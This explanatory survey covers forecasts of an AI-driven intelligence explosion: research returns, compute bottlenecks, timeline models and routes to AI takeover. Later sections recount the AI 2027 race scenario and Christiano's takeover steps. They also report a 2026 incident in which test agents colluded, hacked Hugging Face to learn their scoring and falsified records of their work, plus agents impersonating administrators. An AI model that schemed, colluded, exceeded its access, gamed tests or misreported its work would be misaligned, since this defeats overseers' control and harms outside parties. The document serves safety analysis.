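Most of the central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges include values below it, and the data behind them are poor. The chess estimate comes from Stockfish, an open-source program. Its research effort could be measured by counting only the people working on the leading chess programs or everyone who studies game-playing software. In a young field the narrower group grows faster, which gives a lower r. Erdil and colleagues found that often no measure of research effort explains the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

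Language models raise the same problem because they borrow ideas from other fields. Ho and Whitfill counted papers on language processing, but the residual connection, an important component of today's models, owes much to work on computer vision. They also had only an average rate of software progress, so they had to assume the rate was constant.

Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that much of that progress could be due to better training data, or to a few innovations that help more as models get larger, rather than to discovering new algorithms. Tadepalli cites a study by Gundlach and colleagues that broke down a 6,930-fold gain in efficiency between 2012 and 2023. Innovations that help more as models get larger contributed a factor of 2,700, and everything else contributed only about 2.6. If that is typical, automated researchers with a fixed number of chips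 could not repeat most of the past gains.

Ho and Whitfill also estimated r using OpenAI's compute spending and staff numbers from late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year, staff 2.3-fold and software efficiency 3-fold. They gave compute two-thirds of the weight and labour one-third, which implies an r of about 0.96. In an explosion driven by software alone, only labour would multiply, so they would cut every estimate of r to a third of its value. All their central estimates would then be below 1.

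Davidson and Houlden reached 1.2 by starting from an estimate for computer vision and adjusting it five times.

| Adjustment | r afterwards |
|---|---|
| Starting estimate | 1.4 |
| Efficient training also makes each AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Developers also improve models after the main training | 4 |
| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers no longer get larger hardware to find new algorithms for | 1.7 |
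| Returns worsen by 2030 as software approaches its limits | 1.2 |

The result is close to the starting point only because large adjustments in opposite directions nearly cancel. Without the first adjustment, r would be about 0.6 and the loop would slow down. Without the adjustment for larger hardware, r would be about 2.1 and the loop would speed up. The adjustments are reasonable guesses, but slightly different guesses could lead to either conclusion. Davidson and Houlden call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation.

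### How large the burst might be

Davidson and Houlden start their simulation when AI can replace each researcher at a company with 30 equally capable copies, each thinking 30 times as fast as a person. They estimate that this would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster than in 2020–2024, with a median of 8. They hold compute constant and put the limit on software progress between 6 and 16 tenfold improvements away.

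They estimate part of that distance by comparing AI training with human learning. They assume that training the first such AI takes 10²⁸ operations, while a human brain performs roughly 10²⁴ in a lifetime of learning. This suggests that software could become about 10,000 times more efficient before it matches human learning. How much further it could improve is mostly guesswork.

The simulation gives about a 60% chance that more than three years of AI progress at recent rates would fit into one year, and about a 20% chance that more than ten years would. It gives roughly a 20% chance of an explosion faster than the median forecast behind *AI 2027*.

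At their median values, most of this comes from the initial jump. A year at eight times the old pace would produce eight years' worth of software progress, which equals four years of total AI progress because they attribute half of past progress to software. The feedback adds little, because each doubling initially takes only about 3% less time than the last. In their model, r also falls steadily as software approaches the ceiling, so an r that starts at 1.2 drops below 1 after a sixth of the possible doublings. Someone who doubts that r is above 1 could therefore still expect several years of progress in a single year.

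### Efficiency and capability

The simple equation treats better AI as equivalent to more AI. Tadepalli objects that this implies enough first-year computer science students would do better research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. His model separates two kinds of improvement. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do at all. Efficiency is how much research it does on those tasks with a given amount of inference compute, the compute used to run finished models.

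For a lasting explosion, AI must both learn to do more research tasks and become more efficient at them. Suppose AI can do 90% of the tasks and becomes almost infinitely efficient at them. If research needs every task in fixed proportions, people can move all their time to the remaining 10%, but this makes the whole process only ten times faster. If AI instead learns to do every task but becomes no more efficient, the company has the same amount of AI labour as before, spread over more tasks. The return on each kind of improvement must be above 1, so the lower return determines whether the explosion lasts.

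For efficiency, Tadepalli divides the growth rate of software efficiency by that of research staff. Efficiency grew about 2.5-fold a year and staff about 2.4-fold, which gives a return of 1.07. For capability, he uses METR's time horizons and the lengths of the tasks in its suite. He estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that previously only people could do. Excluding the horizon growth that came from more compute, he gets a return of 3.45.

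Tadepalli then drew the uncertain inputs at random 200,000 times. Both returns exceeded 1 in 49% of draws, and the return on efficiency was the lower of the two in 80%. He stresses that the 49% is not the probability of an explosion. It depends on the ranges he chose to cover published estimates, which often disagree. The rate of efficiency progress accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome. None of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress produced an explosion, while 85% of the fastest fifth did.

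To judge whether a company could afford enough AI labour to keep accelerating, forecasters need to know how quickly the compute needed for a fixed level of performance is falling. A longer time horizon shows that AI can do more kinds of research, but not that a company could afford to run enough of it. In Tadepalli's model, an explosion can happen without AI automating every task, as long as the share left for people keeps shrinking fast enough.

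The capability estimate assumes that METR's tasks have the same mix of lengths as real AI research, although METR chose them to test models. Even with the lowest value in Tadepalli's range for the effect of task length, and his central values for everything else, the return on capability is still about 1.4. A bigger problem is that the model leaves out the compute needed for experiments. It also counts AI that chooses research directions better than any person only as a gain in efficiency, which may understate what such AI could do.

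### From a doubled pace to a tenfold uplift

Cotra applies similar reasoning in reverse. She starts from METR's finding that Anthropic's capabilities are improving about twice as fast as before, assumes that AI caused this speedup through better software, and works out how much AI must be helping the researchers.

If training compute kept growing at its old rate, the rate of software progress must have more than doubled for the overall rate of AI progress to double. For example, software would have to improve three times as fast as before if it used to account for half of all progress, or 2.5 times as fast if it used to account for two-thirds. Cotra uses a range of 2 to 3 times to allow for uncertainty about the size and cause of the speed-up.

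To estimate how much labour faster software progress would take, Cotra assumes that labour and experimental compute matter equally. The pace of progress then rises with the square root of labour, so making it 2 to 3 times faster takes 4 to 9 times as much.

Finally, faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. At the old pace, new staff and chips made up for the growing difficulty. Staff numbers are still growing at about the old rate, so AI's uplift must keep rising to hold progress at twice the old pace. Cotra estimates that, after several months of this, the uplift is now about tenfold, though she considers the figure very uncertain.

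By this she means that researchers do everything ten times as fast, which is worth much more than giving each of them nine assistants.

The step from software to labour is the weakest, because it assumes that experimental compute did not speed up too. Tadepalli's argument about Anthropic's chips suggests that it did. If research compute rose in step with labour, the speed-up would not need to be squared, and software progress 2.5 times as fast would require a labour uplift of only 2.5. Kwa's central estimate is also 2.5, so his figure and Cotra's could both fit a doubled pace under different assumptions about chips. The required uplift would still be above 2.5 because ideas are getting harder to find.

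### The AI Futures Model

AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) covers the periods before and after full automation and allows for continued growth in compute. It also treats coding as a separate skill from research taste, which is the ability to choose good research directions, select experiments and learn from the results.

In the model, coding labour and experimental compute determine how many experiments a company completes. Multiplying that number by research taste gives its research effort. Research effort improves software efficiency through the same kind of equation as above, in which ideas get harder to find. Better software and more training compute raise effective compute, and as it rises, AI can do more of the coding and develops better taste. Both increase research effort, which improves software efficiency further.

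The first stage ends with the Automated Coder (AC), when a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second ends with the Superhuman AI Researcher (SAR), when a company would prefer automated researchers alone to the best human researchers working without AI. In the third stage, AI improves itself without human researchers until it approaches the limits of intelligence.

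The first version used METR's time horizons to estimate how much effective compute an AC would need, even though the required horizon is unknown. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) therefore added two other methods, one based on how much AI speeds up coding and the other on AI companies' revenue. The update also began to simulate the training runs that companies need before they can use better software in a new model, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

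Research taste matters most in the later stages. Once AI does all the coding, writing code faster adds little because the supply of chips limits how quickly experiments can run. Better taste makes each experiment more valuable. If taste improves faster than ideas get harder to find, each doubling of AI's contribution to research takes less time than the last, even without more compute or better coding. The AI Futures Project calls this a taste-only singularity.

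With Lifland's median settings, if only research taste improves, each doubling takes 20% longer than the one before. In 38% of simulations the doublings get faster, and in 17% they speed up at least as much as in the model behind *AI 2027*, where each took about 30% less time than the last. Many of the remaining simulations still reach superintelligence because compute keeps growing.

The model's estimate of research taste, or skill at choosing experiments, extrapolates far beyond the human range. The model assumes that the best researcher in a thousand chooses experiments worth 3.7 times as much as a median researcher's. By the same formula, an AI three times as far above the median would choose experiments worth about 50 times as much. There is no evidence yet that this formula, which describes differences between people, also holds for AI.

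The model's 33 parameters also make it hard to check. In METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026), Thomas Kwa noted that changing just one of them, which controls whether doublings of the time horizon get easier, could move the AC from 2028 to 2049. He replaced the model with one that has eight parameters and doesn't model research taste separately. In his version, AI never automates all research, and the tasks left to people limit the pace. If AI does a fraction f of the tasks, research labour speeds up by a factor of at most 1/(1−f), which is 2 at 50%, 10 at 90% and 100 at 99%.

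Kwa's assumptions rule out runaway growth, but most of his simulations produce 300 to 3,000 times today's research output by 2035. This is partly because compute keeps growing in his model, though more slowly after 2029. A very large speed-up therefore doesn't require a taste-only singularity, although the fastest takeoffs usually do.

Evidence from Anthropic has since shown that the AI Futures Model probably underestimated the speedup in the early stages. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that METR's findings imply AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast as before. Less than three months earlier, even under Kokotajlo's settings, the most aggressive in the group, the chance of reaching that pace by November 2026 was less than 4%.

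The group responded by keeping only the simulations that match the new figure. This is a reasonable way to learn from a surprise, but the remaining simulations rely on combinations of assumptions that the group had considered unlikely. The selection also depends on METR's estimate of how much of the acceleration AI caused. If Tadepalli's lower estimate is right, the remaining simulations are too fast. Lifland and colleagues looked for errors in the model's parameters and structure that could explain the inaccurate forecast, but reached no firm conclusion.

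## Limits on what automated researchers can achieve

An AI company with a million automated researchers would still have to test the researchers' ideas. Most tests involve training a model, so a company whose chips are all in use might gain little from more researchers. This is the compute bottleneck objection to a software intelligence explosion. Its strength depends on how well research labour can substitute for compute.

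### How fixed compute caps research

Economists describe this with the elasticity of substitution, σ. If researchers become 1% more expensive relative to compute, a company that minimises its costs will use σ% more compute per researcher. The standard formula with a constant σ is the CES production function (for "constant elasticity of substitution"):

F = [γ·K^((σ−1)/σ) + (1−γ)·L^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1))

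F is research effort, K is compute for experiments, L is research labour, and γ is the weight on compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula becomes the simpler Cobb-Douglas function, F = K^γ · L^(1−γ).

Suppose K and L both start at 1 with equal weights, and AI then adds labour while compute stays fixed. If σ is below 1, the exponent on L is negative, so the labour term shrinks towards zero as L grows. This leaves only the compute term, so research effort can never exceed 2^(σ/(1−σ)) times its starting level.

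| Research labour | σ = 0.5 | σ = 0.8 | σ = 1 (Cobb-Douglas) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 times | 2.7 times | 3.2 times |
| 1,000 times | 2.0 times | 8.3 times | 32 times |
| 1,000,000 times | 2.0 times | 14 times | 1,000 times |
| Unlimited | 2 times | 16 times | No cap |

The caps are lower if compute is given more weight than labour. With the two-thirds weight that Ho and Whitfill gave compute, the cap at σ = 0.8 falls from 16 to about 5.

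A cap eventually ends the acceleration, because ideas keep getting harder to find after research effort stops growing. Research could still speed up a lot before then. At σ = 0.8 and equal weights, 1,000 times the labour speeds up research about eightfold, which matches Davidson and Houlden's median estimate of the initial jump from automation. At σ = 0.5, no amount of extra labour could produce a jump that large.

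### Two opposite estimates of σ

Whitfill and Wu tried to estimate σ for OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025). They had 27 observations, each covering one company in one year between 2014 and 2024. Their first method compares research compute per employee with the ratio of wages to compute prices. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies used far more of it per employee. This method gives a σ of 2.58, which implies that labour could easily replace compute.

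The second method counts experiments instead of raw compute, because larger models may need larger experiments. Whitfill and Wu divided each company's research compute by its training compute to get the number of near-frontier experiments it could run, each about as large as its main training runs. Training runs grew so fast that each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, even as compute became cheaper. Companies still spent a growing share of their money on compute, as they would if researchers could not do without these experiments. The resulting estimate of σ is −0.10. In theory, σ can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

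Neither estimate is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, the ratio that The Information had reported for OpenAI in 2024. The number of near-frontier experiments therefore never changes in their data, and they warn that the second estimate "could be badly wrong". *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites a very different estimate, that OpenAI used 90% of its research and development compute that year for experiments and only 10% for final training runs. A wrong ratio would not distort the results if the true one had stayed constant, but nobody outside the companies knows whether it did.

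The first estimate also depends on how Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices. One alternative lowers the estimate to 0.89. Because that is below 1, there would be a cap, but with equal weights the cap would be more than 300-fold.

### Getting more from each experiment

Sceptics often take a value of σ from other industries. One estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing is 0.7, which with equal weights would cap the speed-up at about fivefold. In Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Tom Davidson argues that σ is higher in AI research. Studies of other industries usually cover labour-to-capital ratios that varied only about twofold, while automation could multiply research labour by thousands. They also measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Davidson cites a survey of eight AI researchers whose median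 guess was that progress would be six times faster if all of a company's researchers were as good as its best one instead of its median one. Better researchers could design more informative experiments, stop failing ones early and learn more from small ones.

Davidson adds that if better algorithms make training twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. A sceptic can reply that the company will also train more capable models, so near-frontier experiments will stay as scarce as before. Davidson answers that algorithms kept improving over the past decade even though near-frontier experiments became much scarcer, because training runs grew faster than the world's supply of compute. This is good evidence that algorithmic progress doesn't strictly need near-frontier experiments, but it doesn't show what extra researchers could do with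 fixed compute, because total compute grew enormously over the same years.

His best guess, an informed intuition rather than a measurement, is that σ lies between about 0.83 and 1. He chose this range mainly because, after discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, he finds a cap below tenfold implausible. At σ = 0.83 the cap is 32-fold, and he concludes that compute would probably not hold back an explosion until its late stages. The cap would still reduce the speed-up somewhat before then. With 1,000 times the labour, research would speed up about tenfold at σ = 0.83, compared with 32-fold at σ = 1.

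Anthropic's recent progress provides a partial test. Cotra's reasoning implies that the company's software is improving two to three times as fast as before. With σ = 0.5 and equal weights, extra labour alone could at most have doubled the pace. But if Anthropic also added research compute, as Tadepalli argues, σ could still be that low.

Companies could measure σ more directly. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* proposes giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. It also proposes testing whether algorithms that work in small training runs still work in large ones. The second test needs enough compute for a frontier training run, so few organisations could do it. As a much cheaper start, Cunningham and colleagues suggest asking research managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the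 compute, or both.

Cunningham and colleagues also try to avoid the question of σ by estimating the strength of the whole feedback loop. They calculate that a one-point rise in the Epoch Capabilities Index must make AI research at least 15% more productive for progress to keep accelerating without more people or chips. They roughly estimate that the gain per point has been 9% since coding agents launched, and is rising. That estimate relies on AI companies' reports of how much AI helps their engineers, and such reports can be far too high.

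### Training runs take months

Some research takes calendar time even with unlimited chips. A large training run can take three months or more, according to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026). In Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord shows that AI progress cannot head towards infinity on a finite date unless the time for each round of improvement quickly shrinks towards zero. Even if that time does not shrink this way, progress could still be faster than exponential.

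Suppose a company trains a new model every three months. The first model doubles the efficiency of the company's software, and the next three multiply it by a further 4, 8 and 16. Efficiency then rises 1,024-fold in a year, compared with 16-fold if each model had only doubled it. A minimum training time therefore slows the feedback without stopping it. It makes a takeoff within days very hard, but the nine-month takeoff in *AI 2027* is long enough for three training runs of this length.

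Companies could also shorten the wait by repeatedly improving a model after its main training run, or by using more efficient algorithms to reach the same ability sooner. Chan and colleagues mention both methods but say it's unclear how much either would help.

### Tasks that resist automation

When AI can do 90% of research tasks, the speed-up is limited to tenfold only if research needs every task in fixed proportions. Tadepalli's model lets extra work on automated tasks partly make up for too little work on the others. It uses a second elasticity, between research tasks instead of between labour and compute. With the value he chose, 0.61, unlimited AI labour on 90% of tasks could multiply research output by up to about 370, while automating half the tasks would allow only about a sixfold gain. Nobody knows the right elasticity, so forecasters could not tell how close research is to its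 limit even if they knew the exact share of work that was automated.

Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help much more with some parts of AI development than with others, which could produce temporary growth spurts. Suppose training a model involves two processes that cost the same, and AI makes one of them almost free. The total cost nearly halves, but further improvements to that process save almost nothing. A process can also be near its own limit. If a program already runs at half of a chip's theoretical speed, research can at most double its speed on that chip. In the data, a temporary spurt would look like the start of an explosion, so the doubled pace at Anthropic could be either.

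A bottleneck task delays the feedback until AI learns to do it, and stops the feedback entirely only if AI never learns. Automation is currently moving quickly. Chan and colleagues report that the share of Anthropic's research and development work that AI did on its own, with only broad human oversight, rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% by August. But GPT-6 still fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks, which experienced people can finish in hours or days.

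### Erdil's case for a slow start

Erdil (2025), in *The case for multi-decade AI timelines*, argues that a researcher's job is much messier than writing code and interpreting results. He therefore doubts that AI research will be much easier to automate than remote work in general. He expected automating remote work to take about 20 years.

That figure starts from a revenue trend. Erdil estimates that AI would earn about $20 trillion a year if it did all the world's remote work. If Nvidia's revenue kept growing exponentially, it would reach that level in seven or eight years. He expects slower growth, because industries that grow this fast usually slow down. Internet companies' revenue doubled every year in the 1990s, but the growth rate fell by a factor of ten after the dotcom boom.

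Revenue is a reasonable guide to how quickly AI spreads through the economy, but a company could automate its own research long before AI earns $20 trillion. Erdil's timeline applies to research only if research is about as hard to automate as other remote work. The figures from Anthropic suggest research is easier to automate, at least in part. Erdil described his arguments against a software explosion as "not very strong", and by November 2026 his median estimate for full automation had moved to 2040.

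Erdil also expects AI workers to be slower and more expensive than many forecasters assume. Computers are billions of times faster than people at arithmetic, but he put their advantage at about 1,000 times for translation and less than 10 times for multi-step tasks carried out by agents. This fits Moravec's paradox, which holds that the tasks people find easy are often the hardest for computers. Evolution has had a long time to make human brains efficient at those tasks.

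Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI could run the equivalent of 20 million automated researchers, although they think the true number could be ten times higher or lower. The company can generate about 10 trillion tokens (short pieces of text) a day, and a model uses roughly 500,000 on a research task that would take a person a working day. They assume that expert-level AI would cost no more to run than current systems. If it needed 1,000 times as many tokens, OpenAI could run only 20,000 researchers, but that would still be several times as many people as a leading AI company employs in research. High running costs would therefore weaken the feedback and could delay its start, but they probably would not prevent it.

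### Weak judgment and poor learning

Current AI is much better at solving clearly stated problems than at deciding which problems matter. Dwarkesh Patel, a podcaster who interviews AI researchers, argues in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that this weakness will hold back AI research less than one might expect. He had recently thought superintelligence was most of a decade away, but now expects it by 2030, partly because of AI's progress in mathematics. In 2023, models could not reliably add four-digit numbers. In 2026, AI took 88 hours to solve a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven math problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. It did so without much ability to ask deep questions or found new fields.

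Patel thinks this kind of skill is even more valuable in AI research. Mathematicians want to understand why a result is true, while AI companies mostly want to know whether a new method produces better models. He believes people could find many useful methods by combining known ideas and persisting. His example is the transformer, the design behind today's language models. An AI researcher he knows argues that people could have invented it two years earlier, because they already knew that attention, its central mechanism, was useful.

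The comparison with mathematics is imperfect because a failed proof wastes only the compute spent on reasoning, while a failed idea for a new model may also waste an experiment. Poor judgment makes the compute bottleneck worse and should slow the feedback, because researchers that choose badly use more compute for each discovery. But Chan and colleagues cite cases in which models were better than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work, so AI's judgment isn't weak everywhere.

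Another objection is that companies can't train AI to do research well without a good measure of general progress. In Patel's *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), the critic Cindy Wu argues that turning vague goals into measures that AI can't game is most of the work of building AGI. Patel suggests several measures, including how well a model predicts text it has not seen, how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity. The first takes few resources and developers already use it, but it doesn't capture everything people want from AI. The third is a much closer test of scientific ability, but it requires a new model each time, and most attempts would fail, which gives little information about smaller improvements.

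Current models also learn poorly on the job, whereas a new employee improves over months by remembering corrections and noticing what a particular team needs. Patel has argued for over a year that this weakness makes models less productive, and he says GPT-6 still can't replace his video editor. He expects automated researchers to fix the problem by making as much progress in one year as separated GPT-3 from GPT-6. In Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo similarly predicts that limitations such as the large amount of data that models need will "melt away".

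This reply works only if AI can automate research before it learns well on the job. That may be possible, since an AI company can write detailed instructions and give its models records of past experiments. But if good research depends on what a researcher learns over months on a project, the feedback wouldn't start until people had solved the learning problem themselves.

### Data from outside the laboratory

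Erdil expects shortages of both compute and real-world data to limit software progress. Patel replies that most improvements in training data come from work that AI researchers already do. He and Jerry Han, a Princeton student, compared public collections of training text and model designs from 2019 to 2026. They found that in the main stage of training, better data accounted for more of the progress than better designs did. The data had improved mainly through better filtering and more synthetic (model-generated) text. Automated researchers could do both without experts in other fields. The study covered only public data and one stage of training, so it provides little evidence about the private data that companies buy from experts.

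The need for outside data also varies by field. Chan and colleagues point out that an AI can quickly change a training method, run it and measure the result, while in biology it may have to wait for slow and expensive laboratory work. A lack of real-world data is therefore unlikely to stop AI from getting better at AI research, but it could keep that progress from spreading to other skills. Cunningham and colleagues describe this possibility as a narrow acceleration, in which AI improves very quickly at writing better algorithms but not at most other work.

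Erdil accepts that AI could eventually set off explosive growth by another route. AI would first automate much of the economy, which would then produce the chips and data for further progress. That feedback would be slower to start because it needs factories, power plants and many businesses to change, not just a few AI companies.

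## From automated research to a takeover

Even if automated research produces AI far more capable than any person, a takeover need not follow. The AI must also be misaligned, with goals that taking control would serve. It needs means to act, such as access to computers, money, machines or people who carry out its instructions. And the people responsible for it must either miss what is happening or fail to stop it. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) gives nearly the same list of conditions and thinks there are enough of them to make a takeover unlikely.

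These conditions affect one another. A company that hands its daily operations to AI gives the AI the means to act and makes switching it off more expensive, so managers have more reason to explain away a warning.

The condition about goals is the hardest to test in advance. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) take the strongest position in *The Problem*, written for the research institute MIRI. They argue that superintelligence would very likely pursue goals and that these would very likely be the wrong ones. *AI 2027* describes one way this could happen. In its scenario, developers mostly reward a model for succeeding at tasks. They also try to reward honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable claims they can't tell honest answers from answers that only look honest. The model ends up with whatever goals led to the highest scores. Part of this is already visible, since models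 do game their tests, but nobody has shown that such training produces lasting goals that favour taking power.

### The point of no return

The point of no return is the moment after which people could not regain control even if they tried. A visible takeover comes when AI systems openly refuse orders or use force. Years could separate the two, and a takeover could be complete at the point of no return without anyone noticing.

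In an interview with AXRP (2021), Paul Christiano described how a takeover might happen without an attack. He imagined people delegating their work to 100 billion AI workers, which together would be much more powerful than humanity. People could not undo the arrangement, because by then almost all the work in the world would be done by AIs that opposed undoing it.

### The race ending of *AI 2027*

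In the race ending, the point of no return comes about two and a half years before the visible takeover.

| Date in the scenario | Step | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| September 2027 | Agent-4 is better at AI research than any human, and its goals differ from the intended ones | Capability extends measured trends; the goals are conjecture |
| October 2027 | A committee votes to keep using it | Conjecture, though competition between companies is real |
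| November 2027 | Agent-4 designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4 | Conjecture |
| December 2027 | Officials start to depend on Agent-5, and people lose their last real chance of control | Conjecture |
| 2028 | The US and China build robot factories in special economic zones | Conjecture, with wartime production as a precedent |
| 2029 | The American and Chinese AIs arrange a joint successor, Consensus-1 | Conjecture; agents have cooperated, but only within one company |
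| Mid-2030 | Consensus-1 kills nearly everyone with biological weapons | Conjecture |

Agent-4 never escapes from its data centre. The authors thought escape was possible but that an AI in this position would gain more by staying, because a company that trusts it will let it design the next system. By the time researchers find signs of trouble, Agent-4 runs much of the company's daily business, including its cybersecurity. The authors add in a footnote that it is very plausible nobody would have caught such a system.

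In the AI 2027 scenario, Agent-5 could plausibly attempt an open coup in December 2027, but people could still probably switch it off. It gathers influence through advice and favours instead. AI 2027 calls this "probably the last month" in which people had a plausible chance of controlling their future. They lose control because those who could switch Agent-5 off no longer want to. The point of no return therefore depends on persuasion and people's reliance on the AI, and hardly at all on robots or weapons. This step is also among the least supported by evidence, since no AI has yet gained that kind of hold over a government.

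After that, the story has no dramatic sign of treachery until 2030, and people grow more trusting with every quiet week. Consensus-1 waits because more power makes its success more certain. If such a system would behave this way, a long period without trouble would be poor evidence that people were still in control.

### Christiano's account

Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave a less detailed account in November 2026. Most of it comes from his lectures in Toronto, which Gibbs reported in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments* (2026), and from an interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026). The fourth step below, from a company to a state, comes from Ajeya Cotra, whom Steckler quotes.

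1. **AI takes over more of AI development, and progress speeds up.** This rests on a measured trend, the doubled pace at Anthropic.
2. **Within a few months, AI goes from moderate effects to superhuman ability.** This is conjecture, and it depends on the feedback from automated research staying strong.
3. **The company can no longer control its systems.** Christiano thinks this is quite likely at some point in a rapid intelligence explosion. Incidents at OpenAI show agents getting past restrictions, but no company has lost control of its own operations.
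4. **The systems gain power outside the company.** Agents that run the company also control how it develops later systems. If governments and armies depend on those systems, the agents could seize military power. This is conjecture.
5. **Officials try to regain control and fail.** The systems recruit human allies and exploit disputes between governments, companies and the public. This is conjecture too.

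Christiano expects much of the damage in the last step to come from confusion. People might not be able to tell whether an AI was out of control or a government or company was abusing it. A government that wanted to shut systems down would then have trouble explaining why, and opponents could sincerely believe that the shutdown was the real abuse. The AI would only have to keep people divided for long enough, which is much less demanding than the scenario in *AI 2027*, where one system wins the trust of nearly everyone who matters.

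Christiano also doubts that institutions would notice trouble in time or be in a position to act on it. Weak security at the leading companies means a rival could steal a powerful system, or the methods for building it, while its developer held it back. A company might then recognize the danger and still refuse to stop, which is why Christiano wants a pause before that happens. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, remarks that Christiano might have described much the same world in 2016, except for the timing. Christiano now considers the risk of a takeover within a year closer to 10% than to 1%.

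### The Hugging Face break-in

The most detailed evidence on how AI agents might act together comes from an incident in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, Cotra and another METR researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating, and published their findings in METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

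OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test in which each agent must break into a piece of software and retrieve data as proof. The agents ran on several models, and OpenAI meant to keep them isolated from one another. By mistake, some received impossible tasks. On 8 July an agent with one of these tasks started a message board, and more than 50 others joined within hours. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

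The agents organised themselves quickly. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and the recipients often passed parts of the work to others. Nine of 30 agents that METR chose at random had at some point received work that began with this coordinator. Some agents ran experiments that put their own tasks at risk so that the group could learn from the results. Together, the agents reached milestones that none could have reached alone. In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra (2026) writes that she had expected to find a few agents that had broken out independently. She calls the incident a major warning shot and says it may be the last.

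The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how their test was scored. METR found that they could already produce the right answers within hours, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained them. The early explanation, repeated in The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*, was that they wanted to steal solutions to the test. The agents also studied how to falsify the records of their own work, and METR found small falsified passages in about 7% of the transcripts it evaluated.

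Agents that were only trying to pass a test attacked an outside company. This supports Bostrom's argument about seeking power as a means to other goals, although these agents sought only access and information. They recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks and joined anyway. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* also describes an agent that judged the plan malicious and refused to join.

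The incident doesn't show that the agents wanted lasting power, or anything beyond the test. One general way to cheat would have helped all of them, which makes cooperation much easier than among systems with conflicting goals. OpenAI had also encouraged some of this behaviour by training a model to collaborate with other agents and to keep trying when a task seemed impossible, according to *The Rise and Fall of Agent Civilizations* (Patel, 2026). The attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, so it provides little evidence about whether they could have held out against people trying to stop them.

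METR's evidence has gaps. The investigators relied heavily on AI agents, which were often unreliable, to analyse about 1,300 extremely long transcripts. Their investigation also excluded a later incident in which, in Patel's account, agents took over part of OpenAI itself. Patel finds that incident more concerning. It is also closer to what Christiano fears, because the agents compromised their own developer's systems.

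Moody (2026), in *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"*, argues that "rogue" is an unhelpful anthropomorphism. His examples include agents that impersonated a wiki's administrator and others that invented human identities during tests by the UK's AI Security Institute. These incidents look more like agents pursuing assigned tasks by forbidden means than a plan to take control. That is a reason to doubt that current agents are seeking a takeover, but the methods they used are less reassuring, since deception and unauthorised access would be useful for almost any goal.

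### Factories, armies and secrecy

Kaveh (2026), a physicist and science-fiction writer, accepts in *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever* that superintelligence is possible but rejects the last part of *AI 2027*. He complains that such scenarios devote tens of thousands of words to computer science and only a few vague paragraphs to killing everyone. Even a clever plan would require moving material across the globe, which takes a long time, so the physical world differs from chess, where a stronger player wins even if nobody can predict how. Kaveh also argues that keeping a worldwide operation secret would require "impossible logistics."

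The figures in *AI 2027* give this objection some support. By the end of 2028, the special zones produce a million robots a month, and *AI 2027* estimates that such an economy would double in about a year on its own. At that rate, output would be little more than two million robots a month in early 2030, when the robot economy has filled the zones and large parts of the ocean. Trade with the human economy speeds up growth in the story, but growth would have to be much faster than one doubling a year to fit those dates.

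Secrecy is less of a problem for the scenario, because nearly all of the building happens in the open. Governments waive the rules, investors provide trillions of dollars and people do much of the construction. The AIs need to hide only their intentions until the final attack. In an interview with Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo similarly suggested converting car factories to make robots, as countries converted factories in wartime, and having AI coach unskilled workers through their phones. Whoever did this first would gain enormous economic and military advantages, so people would have strong reasons to help. Although these incentives might lead people to build the factories, they don't explain why construction would keep to the scenario's timetable.

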